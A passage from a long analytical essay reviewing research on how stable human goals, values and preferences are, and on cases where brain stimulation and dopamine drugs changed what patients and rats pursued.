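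These experiments count against the idea that people act mostly from habit and attribute goals to their actions afterwards. When people know an action is no longer useful, they usually stop doing it, at least if they learned it only a few days earlier. The experiments don't test the stronger claim that nearly everything people do is repetition, because that claim concerns actions practised for years, and no laboratory has trained anyone for that long.

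### Sticking with a goal

A person can also be too attached to a goal. Holton and colleagues studied this in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024). The vmPFC, or ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is a region behind the forehead that is involved in judging what things are worth. In their task, people built up progress toward a goal over a series of decisions. Each time, they could continue or give up their progress for an alternative that might now be better.

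It often makes sense to carry on in such a task, because someone who is nearly finished has less left to do, but people carried on more than this could justify. While pursuing a goal, they became less sensitive to how good the alternatives were, though they still noticed changes in the goal itself. In a separate test, those who persisted most also paid the most attention to things related to their goal. In 30 healthy people, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted who would be more committed. Among 26 patients with brain damage, those with damage to this region gave up goals more readily and so did better at the task.

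An ideal maximizer would compare all the available goals at every step and switch as soon as doing so would earn more points. Holton's healthy volunteers instead turned their attention away from the alternatives, so they earned fewer points but stuck with each goal for longer. This kind of goal stability makes someone worse at optimizing for points but better at optimizing for whichever goal she is pursuing.

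Outside the laboratory the same bias might be useful. A person with an offer to leave medicine rarely knows exactly what the offer is worth, and if she reconsidered her career every morning she would have little time left to pursue it. Gloor's habit of redescribing the option he turns down sounds like the same narrowing of attention. But Holton's volunteers held on to a goal for minutes, and we would need other evidence to show that people who do this also stay in a career.

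### From an hour to a life

Suppose the two rounds with the blue and red accounts had been ten years apart, with hours of study and hours of rehearsal in place of points. At twenty the student chooses study, even though each hour of it means giving up more than an hour of rehearsal, and at thirty she does the reverse. If we scored all her choices together, they would violate GARP and get a score below 1. If we scored each year separately, she might be consistent in both. GARP doesn't take dates into account, so we can't use it to tell a muddled person from one who has changed her mind. Choi and colleagues note that a utility function may contain a hidden factor, such as time, and that choices can violate the axiom if that factor changes. It is unlikely to change much in a single sitting.

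Short experiments also reveal few habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. In another study they describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn in a cinema but not in a meeting room. An experiment in an unfamiliar room, with unfamiliar symbols, removes many of the cues that normally trigger habits, so it probably makes people look more goal-directed than they are at home.

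Even in the laboratory, a person's score may reflect the session more than their usual way of choosing. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) examined how stable measures from the two-step task are over time, and made them more reliable by using reaction times as well as choices. Unless a measure gives similar scores when a person is retested, researchers can't use it to tell whether that person has started to plan more or less.

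The largest gap in these studies is that the experimenter nearly always supplies the goal. People try to win points, get four in a row or avoid a shock because somebody has asked them to, and most go along with it until the session ends. This is good evidence that people can take up a goal at short notice and pursue it competently, like the builders who would put up whatever house was on the blueprint. The student could plan for an exam. Her difficulty at twenty-one was that her old goal no longer appealed to her and nobody gave her a new one.

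The link between consistency and wealth is the only result here that spans decades. It suggests that the ability to choose consistently lasts, or at least that its effects add up. But it doesn't show that people's goals are stable, because a household could grow rich through thirty years of consistent decisions while its members changed their minds several times about what the money was for.

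## How far goals and values change over a lifetime

Researchers who follow people for decades usually ask them to rate how important things like wealth, family or adventure are, and ask again years later. They summarize the answers in two ways that are easy to confuse. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their places relative to one another, and mean-level change is how far the group's average moves.

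Suppose four people rate the importance of getting rich from 0 to 10 at age 20 and again at 40. Here are two ways it could turn out:

| | At 20 | At 40, if everyone cools on money | At 40, if they trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Omar | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Pia | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Sam | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Correlation with ratings at 20 | | 1 | −1 |

A group's rank order and average can each stay the same even when every member's values change. Suppose four people rate how important money is to them, and the average is 7. If all four ratings fall but their order stays the same, rank-order stability is perfect. If the four people swap ratings instead, the average is still 7.

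Neither measure shows whether Nina's own priorities changed. If her rating for money falls from 9 to 6 while her rating for family falls from 8 to 5, she still puts money first. If a goal is a ranking of outcomes, it depends on the order of her own ratings, which researchers report less often.

### Life goals from college to midlife

In 1992, 508 new students at Berkeley rated about two dozen life goals from 1 to 5, including having a career, having children and being an accomplished musician. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (Atherton and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers 251 of them gave at about age 41. The correlations below allow for measurement error, and changes in the average are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ.

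| Type of goal | Correlation, age 18 to 40 | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| Family and relationships | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Artistic | 0.57 | −0.38 |
| Political | 0.46 | −0.40 |
| Helping others | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Pleasure and excitement | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Career and wealth | 0.36 | −0.16 |

The average correlation is 0.49. If ratings follow a bell curve, about two in three people in the top half of the class at 18 would also be in the top half at 40, and one in three would have moved to the bottom half. With no correlation, the split would be even.

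An earlier section used an invented 5 percent annual chance of dropping a goal. For a very rough estimate from data, suppose that each year a fixed share of people, p, replace their old rating with one drawn at random from the group. The correlation between ratings n years apart would then be (1 − p)ⁿ. It averaged 0.63 over the four years of college, which implies that about 11 percent of people changed each year. Over the next eighteen years it averaged 0.55, which implies about 3 percent.

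If people changed at random in this way, the correlation over the whole period should be 0.63 × 0.55, or about 0.35, but it was 0.49. The correlation was also higher than predicted for every type of goal. Some people seem to have moved away from what they wanted at 18 and later moved back, as the student did when she returned to medicine. People's moods on the day of the survey at 22 could also explain the difference.

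The average importance of every type of goal fell. People did not seem to be swapping one goal for another, because those whose ratings fell most for one type tended to lower their ratings of others more too. Atherton and colleagues suggest that some people had achieved their goals by 40, while others had decided theirs were out of reach. A lower rating therefore doesn't always reflect a change in values. For example, a woman with three children may rate "having children" lower because she has already had them.

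The questions were also very broad. Someone who left medicine for law could have given the same answers before and after, because no question mentioned either profession. The results therefore suggest that people's broad aims are moderately stable, but they provide little evidence of how long people stick with particular projects. The data also come from one university, and half the original students had dropped out of the study.

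### What people value

Values are more abstract than life goals. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values, including security, power, hedonism and benevolence, which means caring for the people close to you. Some values conflict, so a person who cares a lot about excitement usually cares less about security.

Most studies that have tracked adults' values lasted only three months to three years, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. The rank-order correlation over those twelve years averaged 0.44 across nine values.

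The correlation was 0.44 after twelve years, but it was already down to 0.53 after one. It is unlikely that people's values change almost as much in one year as in twelve, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is probably noise, such as people answering carelessly or reading a question differently the second time. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, 0.53 is about the highest correlation these questions could produce, and the true correlation over twelve years would be about 0.83 (0.44 ÷ 0.53). It would be lower if some of the first year's change was real.

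Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, and a quarter of people scored below 0.47. Someone could score 0.70 even if their most important value had changed. For example, a man who ranked benevolence first and hedonism fifth in 2008 would score exactly 0.70 if he later swapped those two, his sixth value with his seventh, and his eighth with his ninth.

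Some of the agreement between the two rankings also comes from priorities that people share, rather than from personal stability. Most people rank benevolence near the top and excitement near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings would probably agree to some extent.

Young adults changed most. Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, had an average correlation of 0.48 between their two rankings, compared with 0.64 for baby boomers. Millennials came to care less about power and excitement and more about security. The oldest generation's average priorities hardly changed.

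*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed a group of German peace activists and sympathizers for eighteen years, from an average age of 28 to 46. The main analysis covers 242 people, who rated values on a scale from 0 to 8. Their average rating for order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16. Their average rating for pleasure, daring and creativity fell from 4.76 to 4.58 in their thirties, then returned to 4.76, so comparing only the first and last surveys would have missed the change.

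In this group, differences between people accounted for a little over half of the variation in ratings. The rest came from the same person giving different answers at different times, but steady trends explained only about 3 to 5 percent of the variation. Each person's ratings mostly seemed to go up and down around their usual level. We would expect this if people's values drifted and recovered, but also if their values stayed the same and they answered imprecisely.

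### Importance without effort

A person can keep rating a goal highly after she has stopped working toward it. At 25, the student could still have rated medicine 5 out of 5 while spending every free evening with her band. A questionnaire would have recorded a stable goal, even though her behavior no longer showed it.

Atherton and colleagues measured only how important people rated their goals, and they explain why effort may change differently. A person can rate any number of goals as important, but time spent on one goal is taken from the others. They cite evidence that people's effort toward their goals tends to increase with age even as their importance ratings fall, though the pattern varies with the goal.

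*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands to estimate how averages change between the ages of 15 and 90. The importance people say religion has for them rises by 0.35 standard deviations, but they attend church about as often at 90 as at 15.

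Health may be part of the reason. Physical limitations increase by about two standard deviations over the same ages, more than anything else Wright and colleagues measured, so some devout people may be unable to get to church. Averages also can't show whether the people who came to value religion more were the same people who stopped going.

People can also keep working toward a goal after it is no longer important to them. A surgeon who has lost interest in medicine might keep operating for another ten years to pay her mortgage. So we can't infer optimization time from importance ratings alone. We would also need to know what people did with their time and whether they changed their plans when something got in the way.

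### Taking risks and waiting for money

Economists usually assume that a person's willingness to take risks and to wait for rewards is stable. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in a systematic review of risk preference measures, tested this assumption for risk-taking, using pooled data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of how much risk someone wants to take.

A model of how retest correlations fall over time gave an estimate of each measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability is therefore roughly the highest correlation a measure could have with itself.

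| Type of measure | Example | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | Asking people whether they generally like to take risks | 0.61 |
| Reported behaviour | Asking how often they had a drink in the past week | 0.60 |
| Choices in a task | Counting how often they pick the riskier lottery | 0.25 |

About three quarters of the differences between people in a typical task were noise, which is a good reason not to treat someone's choices between lotteries in one session as a lasting fact about them. The stability of reported behaviour ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. The high figure for smoking might reflect addiction more than a stable taste for danger.

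More surprisingly, the measures barely agreed with each other. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and around 0.1 or lower if they were of different types. Random error doesn't seem to be the main reason, because differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed. Someone could smoke for thirty years, say throughout that she avoids risks, and choose lotteries of average risk whenever an economist tests her. Each of these would be stable, but a single underlying attitude to risk could hardly explain all three.

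In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger (2015) tested whether people's patience is stable over time. They ran an experiment in 2007 and 2008 at a Boston centre that gave people on low incomes free help with their taxes. Each person made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller amount sooner. One person in ten received the money from one of their choices.

The averages were almost identical in the two years. Only 203 of the roughly 1,400 people in the full sample gave usable answers in both, so the evidence about individuals is much weaker than the full sample size suggests. These people made the same choice 73 percent of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. The correlation between their choices in the two years was 0.46, which is high for such experiments and higher than Meier and Sprenger expected given how noisy the choices were.

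*A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* found an average correlation of 0.67 between people's scores on repeated tests of patience, across 30 publications. The correlations were highest when researchers retested people within a month. Average patience hardly changed between tests.

Even stable preferences would not guarantee stable plans. About 55 percent of people in Boston preferred $35 immediately to $50 in a month, but only about 40 percent preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven. Someone who preferred the $35 only when it was immediate would probably abandon her plan to wait for the $50 if she could reconsider after six months, because the $35 would then be available immediately. She could do this every year without her preferences changing.

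### Expecting to stay the same

People seem to expect to change much less over the next ten years than people ten years older remember changing. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some answered as they thought they would in ten years, and others as they thought they would have ten years earlier. The researchers compared, for example, how much 18-year-olds expected to change by 28 with how much 28-year-olds said they had changed since 18.

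At every age, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said they had changed over the past ten. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform today.

One objection is that people might misremember how much they changed. A writer for The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that Quoidbach and colleagues had no record of how much their own subjects had really changed. The researchers had tried to deal with this by comparing the changes their subjects remembered with those measured in a separate study, which tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The changes were similar in size. They also asked about preferences such as favourite foods, which people can probably remember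 better than how extraverted they used to be, and found the same gap.

Another objection is that people can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates the importance of adventure at 6 and thinks that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 4 or 8. If a questionnaire allows only one answer, her best guess is 6. That looks like a prediction of no change, but she expects to change by 2 points. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg compared this to predicting a share price. An investor's best guess for the price in ten years may be close to today's price, even though she would be amazed if it were exactly the same.

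Urminsky and co-authors later compared predicted, remembered and actual change in personality, values and performance. People underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. If people remember less change than occurred, comparing predictions with memories will make the predictions look more accurate than they are. People were particularly bad at foreseeing changes for the worse.

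Random measurement error also biases comparisons between predicted and actual change. Two tests of the same person will usually give slightly different scores even if the person hasn't changed, so someone who correctly predicts no change will seem to have underestimated how much they would change. I think the illusion is probably real, but smaller than the original comparison suggests.

Haas and Omura, whose research The Psychologist describes, found that the illusion was larger among Americans than among Japanese people. Wright and colleagues provide less direct evidence, because they asked 887 Americans how much people in general change. Respondents thought personality traits changed less than almost anything else on a list of 25 items. In the long-running surveys, average personality changed about as much as most of the other items, and sometimes more.

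If people don't expect their goals to change, their lack of precautions may not show that they would accept the change. The student signed nothing at eighteen that would have kept her in medicine. She may have been happy to let her future self choose, as nostalgebraist thinks people often are, or it may never have occurred to her that she might stop wanting to be a doctor.

### Changed tastes or changed circumstances

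The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker thought their colleagues were too quick to explain behaviour by a change in what people want. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed treating tastes as fixed over time and much the same for everyone, and looking for changes in prices, income, knowledge or skill when behaviour changes. As Meier and Sprenger summarize the argument, a change in preferences can explain too many things to be a useful explanation. This is the same problem noted earlier, that a goal that could change at any date fits any series of choices.

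Stigler and Becker used music as one of their examples. Suppose a man only ever wants enjoyment. At first, an hour of listening to music gives him 2 units of enjoyment and an hour of cards gives him 3, so he plays cards. After a year of concerts he understands music better, and an hour of listening gives him 5 units. He gives up cards and seems to have become a different person, but he still chooses whatever he enjoys most. Stigler and Becker called this accumulated understanding a form of capital.

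This is a better explanation than "his tastes changed" if we can measure his understanding of music. We could check whether other people with the same training also listen more, or whether he returns to cards if he loses his hearing. But if the only evidence that he understands music better is that he listens to more of it, this explains no more than "his tastes changed" does.

The evidence on patience gives Stigler and Becker some support, because average patience in Boston did not change. Some individuals did become more or less patient, but changes in their income, employment or family did not explain it. Much of this may have been random error, which neither side needs to explain. Changes in values are harder to interpret. A German who came to care more about social order between the ages of 28 and 46 may have developed a new taste, or may have the same tastes but now have a house and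 children.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change a person in ways she can't assess beforehand. Some teach her something she could not have learned any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Others change what she cares about. Having a first child can do both. Paul compares this to being offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say they love it, but that you can't understand what it is like until you are one.

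To calculate expected utility, people need to assign a utility to each outcome. Paul argues that before a transformative experience, they cannot find the right utility by imagining the outcome. They also have to decide whether to use their present utilities or the ones they would have afterward. Suppose a woman gives 8 to a life without children and 5 to being a parent, but would give them 3 and 9 if she became a parent. Having a child is then the better choice only by her later utilities. Whichever she chooses, she will probably look back and think she was right.

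One reply is that the woman can ask parents, or look up how satisfied people like her were after having children. Paul objects that this would mean setting aside the woman's own view of her future in one of the most personal decisions she will make. Paul suggests that people could choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. I find evidence from other parents convincing as a way to estimate how the woman would feel as a parent, since people rely on such evidence for most things they haven't tried, but it doesn't settle whether her present or future preferences should count.

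Stigler and Becker could avoid this second problem by saying that her preferences never change. On their account, she has always valued whatever parents get from raising a child, but she doesn't yet have the attachment and experience that would let her get it. Then 9 is the correct number for parenthood, and her 5 is a mistake. Paul's first problem would remain, because she still couldn't find the correct number by imagining parenthood. It is also hard to see how her behavior could show whether she had acquired a new preference or found a new way to satisfy an old one.

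The long-run studies can't easily detect a transformation like this. When Smallenbroek and colleagues began their surveys of values, 19 percent of the German activists had children, and by the end 63 percent did. Their average values moved only modestly. But the survey asked about things like politeness, success and protecting the environment. A parent may now organize most of her life around a child whose importance she could not have rated at 28, because the child had not been born.

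## Drugs and brain stimulation that changed what patients and animals pursued

The effects of drugs and electrodes on behaviour are easier to study than those of parenthood, because a doctor can lower the dose or switch off the current and see what the patient does next. Drugs and electrodes have also produced the observed cases closest to accidental self-modification. Most of the patients wanted relief from pain or from the stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease, but some began to pursue things that neither they nor their doctors had intended.

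### Rats that worked for electric current

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported that rats would work to stimulate their own brains. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds had noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an enclosure where it had earlier received current through an electrode. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and it did so energetically and persistently. X-rays suggested that the tip of the electrode was in or near the septal area, deep in the middle of the brain, but nobody definitively confirmed this.

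In later experiments, some animals endured shocks to get the stimulation, and some pressed a lever for 24 hours or more until they were exhausted. *Dopamine and Beyond* notes that rats will even choose the stimulation over food and water. This counts against the earlier suggestion that staying alive and healthy is a fixed outermost goal, at least for rats receiving this stimulation.

Self-stimulation in the septal area did not interfere with the rats' movement or navigation, according to *Speed and Oscillations*. The experimenters chose the electrode's position and the current's strength, while the rats controlled only when the current came on. When Olds and Milner cut the current, the rats soon almost stopped pressing the lever. They could evidently tell that it no longer worked, but they may still have wanted the current.

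In 1963 a group working under the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University published a human version. They placed electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button, each of which activated one electrode. The man chose whether to press them, but the researchers changed which electrodes they activated and how strong the stimulation was during the experiment. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as a clear example of mind control.

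### A patient who controlled her own stimulator

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had more control over her stimulation than Heath's patient. Surgeons had put an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays sensation to the rest of the brain, to treat her chronic pain, and she could adjust the strength of the current with a dial. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively.

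Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes a report on a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an implant. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the last two years the report covers, she had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing else.

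She could still work out how to get more current, but she did not use her abilities to gain money, allies or anything else that might have secured her supply. She did less and less besides using the stimulator. This matters for whether such a person is a runaway optimizer, which a later section discusses.

She also tried to stop. At times she begged those around her to limit her access to the stimulator, much as Alice the werewolf asks to be chained up. Each time, she demanded it back after a short break, and they gave it to her.

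Her requests are consistent with a single set of goals. Like some of the people in the Boston experiment, she may have been less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones. Someone with steady preferences of this kind might give up the stimulator while its pleasures seemed distant, then demand it back when the urge returned. Stigler and Becker could go further and argue that her tastes had never changed, because the electrode only made a sensation she had always been able to enjoy much easier to get. But that would mean she valued the sensation more than her family for years, even though she had always cared about them and was begging people to take the stimulator away.

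Although the electrode was on one side of the brain, scans by Portenoy and colleagues showed that stimulation increased the use of glucose, the brain's main fuel, in both hemispheres. They concluded that the case established the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. One patient is enough to support that conclusion, but not to show how often such addiction occurs. Mind Hacks mentions a similar report from 2005 about a man with a deep brain electrode, but we can't estimate the rate from two cases without knowing how many patients with such devices used them as their doctors intended.

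### How often dopamine drugs bring on compulsions

Much better evidence of how often this happens comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, in which the brain gradually loses dopamine, a chemical that helps regulate movement. Patients can take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist, which activates dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, problems that doctors call impulse control disorders.

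The neurologists' early evidence was mostly case reports and small samples. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues then studied 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada, in work they published in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they selected patients at random from those with scheduled visits and interviewed them about four behaviours. A manufacturer supported the study. MDedge gives these figures from a conference poster that preceded the published paper:

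| Current disorder | Patients on an agonist | Patients not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

The separate rates for agonist users add up to more than 17 percent, so some people had more than one disorder. Everyone in the table had Parkinson's disease, so the disease alone can't explain the difference between the columns. But doctors chose who got an agonist, and they prescribe these drugs more often to younger patients, who are also more prone to such disorders. A survey taken at a single time also can't show whether the drug or the disorder came first.

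*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) dealt with the second problem by following people over time. Its 411 patients had lived with Parkinson's for five years or less at the start, and specialists interviewed them every year for up to five more. Of the 306 who began without a disorder, 94 (31 percent) developed one. Many of the 306 were in the study for less than five years. Allowing for this, Corvol and colleagues estimated that 46 percent would develop a disorder within five years. The estimate was 52 percent for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12 percent for those who never had.

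If the drugs caused the whole difference, about 40 of every 100 agonist users developed a disorder they would otherwise have avoided. The true number could be much lower or higher. Only 55 of the 411 patients had never taken an agonist, so the 12 percent rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 30 percent. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) adds that the patients were fairly young, which may have raised the rates. However, the risk increased with both the dose and the length of treatment, as expected if the drugs are responsible, and Corvol and colleagues found no comparably strong link with levodopa.

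Newer studies mostly find a higher risk among agonist users, but their estimates of how common the disorders are vary widely. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found them in 15.4 percent of patients on agonists and 6.9 percent of the others. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, reports rates of 12.7 percent among 613 patients and 1.6 percent among 179 people without Parkinson's. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45 percent of patients had at least one such behaviour, but this count included excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, give a range of 2.6 to 34.8 percent across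 the studies they reviewed. The newest review, Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira's *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease* (2026), also reports a high incidence among people taking agonists, though it was not systematic.

### What the drug changed, and whether it wore off

Dopamine agonists are followed by gambling in one patient and binge eating in another, which suggests that they strengthen an inclination the person already had or happened to develop, rather than supply a particular goal. The Spanish study fits this idea, since patients with compulsive behaviours were more likely than other patients to have had a previous impulse control disorder and an impulsive personality before they became ill.

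Patients also keep the abilities they need to pursue the new aim. A patient who gambles has to find money, travel to a casino and perhaps invent an explanation for the missing savings. Laura Boylan, a neurologist who wrote an editorial on Corvol's study, warned that doctors may miss these disorders because patients are ashamed or don't connect them with Parkinson's. She said some patients may not consider them a problem.

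The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes this addict as Frankfurt's main example of a lack of autonomy. The woman with the stimulator was like this, at least on the days when she begged for help. But a man who starts gambling while taking an agonist and sees nothing wrong with it has no wish to change back. He has no reason to mention the gambling to his doctor, so the modification may last longer.

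But because a doctor prescribes the drug, someone other than the patient can often undo the change. Corvol and colleagues followed 30 people with disorders who stopped taking agonists, and half were free of the disorder after a year. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017), an earlier analysis of the same study, found that the disorders remained common even among patients who had more than halved their daily dose, but that those who stopped completely no longer had significantly more of them than patients who had never taken an agonist.

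Half of 30 is only fifteen people, and the researchers did not assign patients at random to stop or continue, so some of the disorders might have gone away anyway. But in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* (2019), 19.1 percent of patients with early Parkinson's had impulsive behaviours, and many of these persisted or got worse. *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (Kon, Ueno and colleagues, 2018) found only four earlier reports on how often such behaviours go away.

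The slow recovery suggests that the drug did more than create a day-to-day urge to gamble, which should have faded soon after the last dose left people's bodies. A person who gambles for two years also forms habits, learns the odds, makes friends at the casino and runs up debts that another win might clear. Any of these could sustain the goal after the drug is gone, though Corvol's results don't show which of them did.

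### Wanting without liking

The gamblers may have felt a stronger pull to gamble without enjoying it more. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has argued for decades that the brain produces the pull of a reward, which he calls "wanting", and the pleasure of it, which he calls "liking", by partly separate means. Researchers measure liking in a rat by putting something sweet in its mouth and counting reactions such as licking its lips. They measure wanting by how hard the rat will work for the sweet thing.

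Wanting, in this sense, is the power of a sight, sound or smell to catch an animal's attention and draw it closer. It varies from moment to moment. The smell of bread is more tempting before lunch than after it, and a former smoker may walk past the same shop many times before going in one day. Wanting is also different from planning, so a person can want a cigarette while firmly intending to give up smoking. Wanting and liking usually go together, but Berridge's theory of addiction is that drugs can make a person crave something more and more without enjoying it any more than before.

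A consistency test such as GARP can't distinguish between pursuing something and enjoying it. If a man reliably chooses gambling but is miserable throughout, a utility function fitted to his choices will describe what he pursues but give the wrong idea of how much he enjoys it.

### Choosing a rat's goal with a laser

In *Optogenetic Excitation of Central Amygdala Amplifies and Narrows Incentive Motivation*, Robinson, Warlow and Berridge (2014) tested this in rats by stimulating the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain that helps make things attractive or frightening. They used optogenetics, in which a virus adds a light-sensitive protein to nerve cells so that a laser can make them fire. The rats had two levers that earned identical sugary rewards, but pressing one of them also switched on the laser for a few seconds.

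When both levers were available, the rats went only for the reward that came with the laser and ignored the other one. They also worked much harder for it. But Neuroscience News' *Study Pinpoints Part of Brain That Triggers Addiction* reports that when no sugar was available, the rats didn't seem to care whether the laser was on or off.

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made the choice harder by offering rats sugar or intravenous cocaine. Control rats, whose brain cells did not respond to the laser, divided their choices about equally. Of the eleven other rats, five got the laser with sugar and six with cocaine. By the fourth day they chose whichever reward came with the laser 87 percent of the time. They took about 3 seconds to go for it when it was available on its own, and about 97 seconds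 for the alternative.

By the MEG formula, a rat that picks the paired reward 87 percent of the time scores about 0.31 nats per choice for the goal of getting it, while a control rat scores close to zero. The experimenters picked this goal and, in four days, made the rats much more goal-directed toward it.

They then tried the same thing with a metal rod that stuck out of the chamber wall and shocked any rat that touched it. Control rats touched it once or twice and then kept away, and most kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threats. For the others, the laser came on whenever they were within two centimetres of the rod. In 20-minute sessions, these rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and about two thirds of them chewed the rod.

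The shocks still seemed to hurt, because these rats flinched as much as the control rats did. But they came back, usually within seconds or minutes. When Warlow and colleagues put a large block in the way, all five rats tested climbed over it, about five times each per session. The laser only came on next to the rod, so it was presumably off when they started climbing. In another chamber, with no rod, rats also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

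Warlow and colleagues doubt that the rats wanted pain. The rats sniffed the rod closely and sometimes held back a paw, as if to avoid a shock, until they got too near. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we can't tell from the number of shocks alone whether a rat is seeking shocks or failing to avoid them. The hesitation and flinching suggest that these rats were failing to avoid them, if we assume that an animal that flinches dislikes what just happened.

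A simpler explanation would be that the rats put up with shocks because the laser feels good. The evidence is mixed. Warlow and colleagues let 29 of their rats earn the laser by itself, and only seven did so to any great extent. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption*, a study from a different laboratory, the stimulation was clearly rewarding, since rats licked empty bottles to get it. Nguyen and Berridge (2025) had an intermediate result in *Wanting what hurts*, with about 60 percent of their rats working for the laser.

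But Nguyen and Berridge compared these rats with the rest. Among rats whose stimulation affected the central amygdala's cells generally, those that worked for the laser touched the rod about 17 times a day, and those that didn't touched it about 14 times. The difference could easily be chance. Warlow and colleagues had also tried a rod that looked nearly the same but gave no shock. Touching it would have triggered the same laser without pain, but the rats showed no special interest in it. So the pleasure of the laser may have added something, but it can't be the main explanation. The stimulation seems to strengthen an animal's response to things that already matter to it, and a harmless rod doesn't matter to a rat.

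The direction of the response also depended on the circumstances. When a tone warned of a shock that the rats couldn't escape, the same stimulation made them freeze for longer. They may have approached the rod because they could decide how close to go.

The attraction depended heavily on the laser. Nguyen and Berridge's rats averaged about 14 shocks a day over three days, compared with fewer than two for the controls. The average fell to between two and three when the researchers left the laser off on the fourth day, and rose to about 11 when they switched it back on the next day. In the earlier experiment, rats without the laser even began to bury the rod. Under Flint's definition, the attraction would be robust to a block in the way but fragile to disturbances to the laser.

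*Incentive motivation* (Warlow and Berridge, 2021) reviews evidence that stimulating this region can also intensify the pursuit of sex and addictive drugs. Warlow and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen naturally in some people who have addictions or harm themselves. Nobody has shown this, and a laser that switches on at exactly the right moment every time is much more precise than any influence a person is likely to encounter.

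### A choice between two states

Like the rats, some patients can switch between two sets of wishes. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually targets the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who began attacking his family and the medical staff two days after his operation. He also tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that his aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, and eventually controlled it with a moderate dose of an antipsychotic.

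In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's. With his brain stimulator on, he could move reasonably well, but he was manic and ran up serious debts, and his doctors judged him unable to make decisions about his own treatment. With it off, the mania cleared and he could decide for himself, but he could hardly leave his bed. His doctors found no setting that gave him both movement and a clear mind, so he could live either in a nursing home with the stimulator off or in a psychiatric hospital with it on.

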